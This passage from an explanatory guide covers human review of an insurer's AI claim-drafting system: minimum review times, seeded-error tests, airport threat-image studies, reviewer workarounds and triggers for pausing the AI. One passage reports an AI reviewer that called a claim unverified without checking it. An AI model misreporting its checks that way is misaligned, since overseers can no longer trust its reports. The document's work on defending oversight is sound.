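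The median time for accurate reviews would be a poor minimum, because half of accurate reviews are faster. Suppose accurate reviews of refusals take 4, 7, 9 or 12 minutes, equally often, so that both the average and the median are eight. If nobody can approve before eight minutes, the average rises to 9.25, and reviewers spend 75 minutes a day waiting, in which they could have checked nine more refusals.

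Setting the minimum review time at the median from the existing log would fail in the opposite way. If most approvals now take ten seconds, the median is about ten seconds too, and the company would make its reviewers' habit of rushing the official standard.

The system flags approvals made faster than the minimum review time but doesn't block them, so the log still shows who rushed. The insurer holds all reviewed payments and letters until four o'clock. If an approval was flagged, a second reviewer checks the claim before any payment or letter goes out.

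The company should not expect the minimum review time to raise its catch rate by itself. When a hospital imposed a minimum time for inspecting the colon, its doctors complied but found no more growths than before. The minimum only identifies approvals that were almost certainly too fast.

The insurer also needs new timings whenever the review screen changes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. If a similar redesign speeds up the insurer's reviewers, the old minimum time will flag good reviews as too short. The faster times wouldn't show that the reviewers check any better.

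### Testing with seeded errors

The insurer still doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch under the new rules, and it can't look the answer up. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. So the insurer has to run its own test, much as Anthropic did when it found that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

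*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out steps for testing whether an AI system can judge scientific work, and they work equally well for testing staff. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, makes one known change, and records the conditions and the time. The insurer would take an old claim, have two people agree on the correct decision, and alter one thing in the AI's draft, such as the policy clause it relies on. The alterations should resemble the errors the outside audit found. The software must block any test letter or payment, even if the reviewer approves it.

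With one test item of each type per day, the test takes about 24 minutes of review time a day and produces 60 results in 20 working days. Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60, a catch rate of 75% with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. This is far above the maximum of 10% before the changes, but the company can't tell whether the true rate is closer to 67% or 83%.

Results for individuals are much less certain. If the three reviewers catch 17, 15 and 13 of their 20 test items, chance could easily explain the difference. The interval for the reviewer who caught 13 runs from 43% to 82%.

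The choice of test items also affects the catch rate. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company, which left a telltale duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A company that planted mostly obvious errors would get an inflated catch rate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking for this by dividing the miss rate for the AI's own errors by the miss rate for planted ones. The insurer's outside auditor can estimate the first rate by re-deciding a random sample of reviewed claims. Suppose she finds 30 wrong drafts, 12 of which reviewers had let through. The miss rate is then 40% for real errors and 25% for planted ones, a ratio of 1.6. With so few errors the gap may be due to chance, but if it persists, the planted errors are too easy to catch. The auditor should also count the good drafts that reviewers rejected.

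### Inserted threats in airport scans

Airports have the most experience with such tests. In a method called *threat image projection*, software inserts fictional weapons and bombs into their X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they find. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum score has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images and, from the ratings, classified 34% as unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through a shoe, and others a gun lying where no attacker would leave it. Of the threats placed among loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those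 in a bag. Unrealistic images are usually easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on inserted threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

The insurer faces the same problem if its test claims have old dates or customer numbers that no longer exist. It can avoid most of this by altering one detail of a recent real claim, which works like placing a threat inside a real bag.

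*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) manages the system. Local managers check each screener's results monthly. Headquarters may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and may check whether images that many people miss are unrealistically hard. But in 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent no results. TSA attributed this partly to software problems that had kept the inserted images switched off for a long time on new X-ray machines. GAO also reports that TSA considered the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes unreliable. The insurer should therefore check every month that reviewers received all 60 test items, and treat missing results as a fault to fix.

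It is less clear that inserted errors make people better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments in which people searched for a letter or for a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, extra targets raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. In the other, two people read each image instead. The extra targets produced more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets.

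Three test items a day are too few to change how common errors seem to the insurer's reviewers. To reach 44%, the company would have to add about 80 a day, which would take up more than half of its review time. It should use seeded errors to measure reviewing, and not rely on them to make reviewers more alert.

The company should tell reviewers immediately when they miss a test item, partly so that they can look at it again while they remember it. It shouldn't also confirm every correct acceptance, because Caruso and colleagues suspect that repeated feedback about finding nothing worsens the low-prevalence effect.

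### How reviewers could get around the controls

A reviewer can still let the minimum review time pass without reading the documents. The record will show if she never opened them, but if she opened them without reading them, only the seeded errors will reveal it.

Software can detect when she pastes the same reason into every claim, but mostly can't detect when she asks a chatbot to write a different one each time. Once a week, a second reviewer should compare ten reasons with the files. A chatbot that works from the AI's draft will tend to repeat the draft's mistakes, so a planted error can also expose reasons written by a chatbot. Even a reason that sounds critical doesn't prove that anyone checked. In one version of Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer was told to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the stated 3% error rate unverified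 but didn't check anything.

The override rate is the easiest measure to fake. Suppose a manager learns that 5% of drafts are wrong and tells the team to override 5%. A reviewer could meet that target by rejecting 20 of the 400 drafts at random. On average only one of the 20 would be wrong, so her catch rate would be 5% and she would delay good decisions for 19 customers. The company should set no target for overrides. It can instead ask the outside auditor to check how many overrides in a sample were justified.

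Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test items, or warn each other about them. The company should therefore show each altered claim to only one reviewer, and only once. If the team catches nearly all the planted errors but the auditor keeps finding real ones, the company should assume that reviewers can spot the tests.

### Monitoring staff and handling urgent claims

The decision record is also a detailed log of how three people spend their day. Reviewers could reasonably fear that a manager will use it to rank them by speed, which would give them a reason to open documents just so the log shows it. The insurer should tell them what it records and why, and leave out anything it doesn't need, such as keystrokes or camera images. Managers see times and test results for the whole team. They look at an individual's results only after enough test items to make those results meaningful,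 which takes most of a year at 20 items a month, and they use them to offer training. If a reviewer spends less than the minimum time on a few claims, those claims get a second check, with no other consequence for the reviewer.

The controls could also leave a customer without heating in January while her claim waits until four o'clock. At the University of Pennsylvania, a block on a risky drug combination delayed treatment that four patients needed. The head of claims can sign another advance rule that lets the software release up to $500 for emergency repairs immediately, with a review the next morning. The software must never refuse an emergency claim by itself. Any refusal it proposes goes to the front of the queue, and one reviewer is on call outside office hours. The company also reviews every urgent claim that the controls delayed, because a catch rate doesn't measure harm from delays.

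### When to pause the AI

The insurer decides in advance which results will stop the AI's drafts from taking effect:

| Measure | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or payment differs from the approved version | One case | Everything the software sends |
| Review time available ÷ time needed for refusals and large payments | Below 1 for two days | New drafts of these types beyond what reviewers can check |
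| Seeded errors caught, of the last 60 | 41 or fewer | Refusals and large payments, unless two people check each one |
| Wrong small payments found in a week's sample of 155 | 12 or more | Automatic payment of small claims |

Even one mismatch between the approved version and the sent version means that the approvals no longer control what customers receive.

Reviewing refusals and large payments takes 900 minutes a day, and the team has 1,080, so the ratio of available to required time is normally 1.2. If one reviewer is ill, it falls to 0.8 and about 22 refusals go unreviewed each day. The random sample of small payments can wait for a day or two, since the money has already gone out, but the company shouldn't quietly drop it.

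The trigger for seeded errors assumes that the company wants a catch rate of at least 80%. If reviewers catch 41 of 60, the whole 95% interval is below that rate. The team caught 45 of 60, which doesn't trigger a pause but doesn't show that the team meets the standard either, so the company should investigate what people missed. Where an error could injure someone, an organisation should instead require evidence that reviewers meet the standard. It would allow the AI to operate only while they caught at least 55 of 60, which puts the whole interval above 80%.

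Twelve wrong payments in a sample of 155 small payments is an error rate of 7.7%, the point at which checking every small payment would become worthwhile. If the true rate is still 3%, a weekly sample would contain 12 or more errors by chance only about three times in a thousand.

Falling review times, few overrides and many approvals without comment shouldn't trigger a pause by themselves, because they have too many innocent explanations. But they are a good reason to plant more errors that week.

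Customers will keep making claims during a pause, so managers will be tempted to delay it. The person who decides whether to pause shouldn't be responsible for the number of claims closed or for building the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising the shutdown and timing it. This would also show the insurer whether its staff can still decide claims without drafts.

To lift a pause caused by missed errors, the company needs new test results. Planting three items a day, it would need a month to get them. It could plant 20 a day and have 60 results in three days, but this would take about two and a half hours of review time daily. Reviewers who meet a planted error every few claims will also probably be more alert than usual, so the company should keep the second check in place until a month of testing at the normal rate has confirmed the result.
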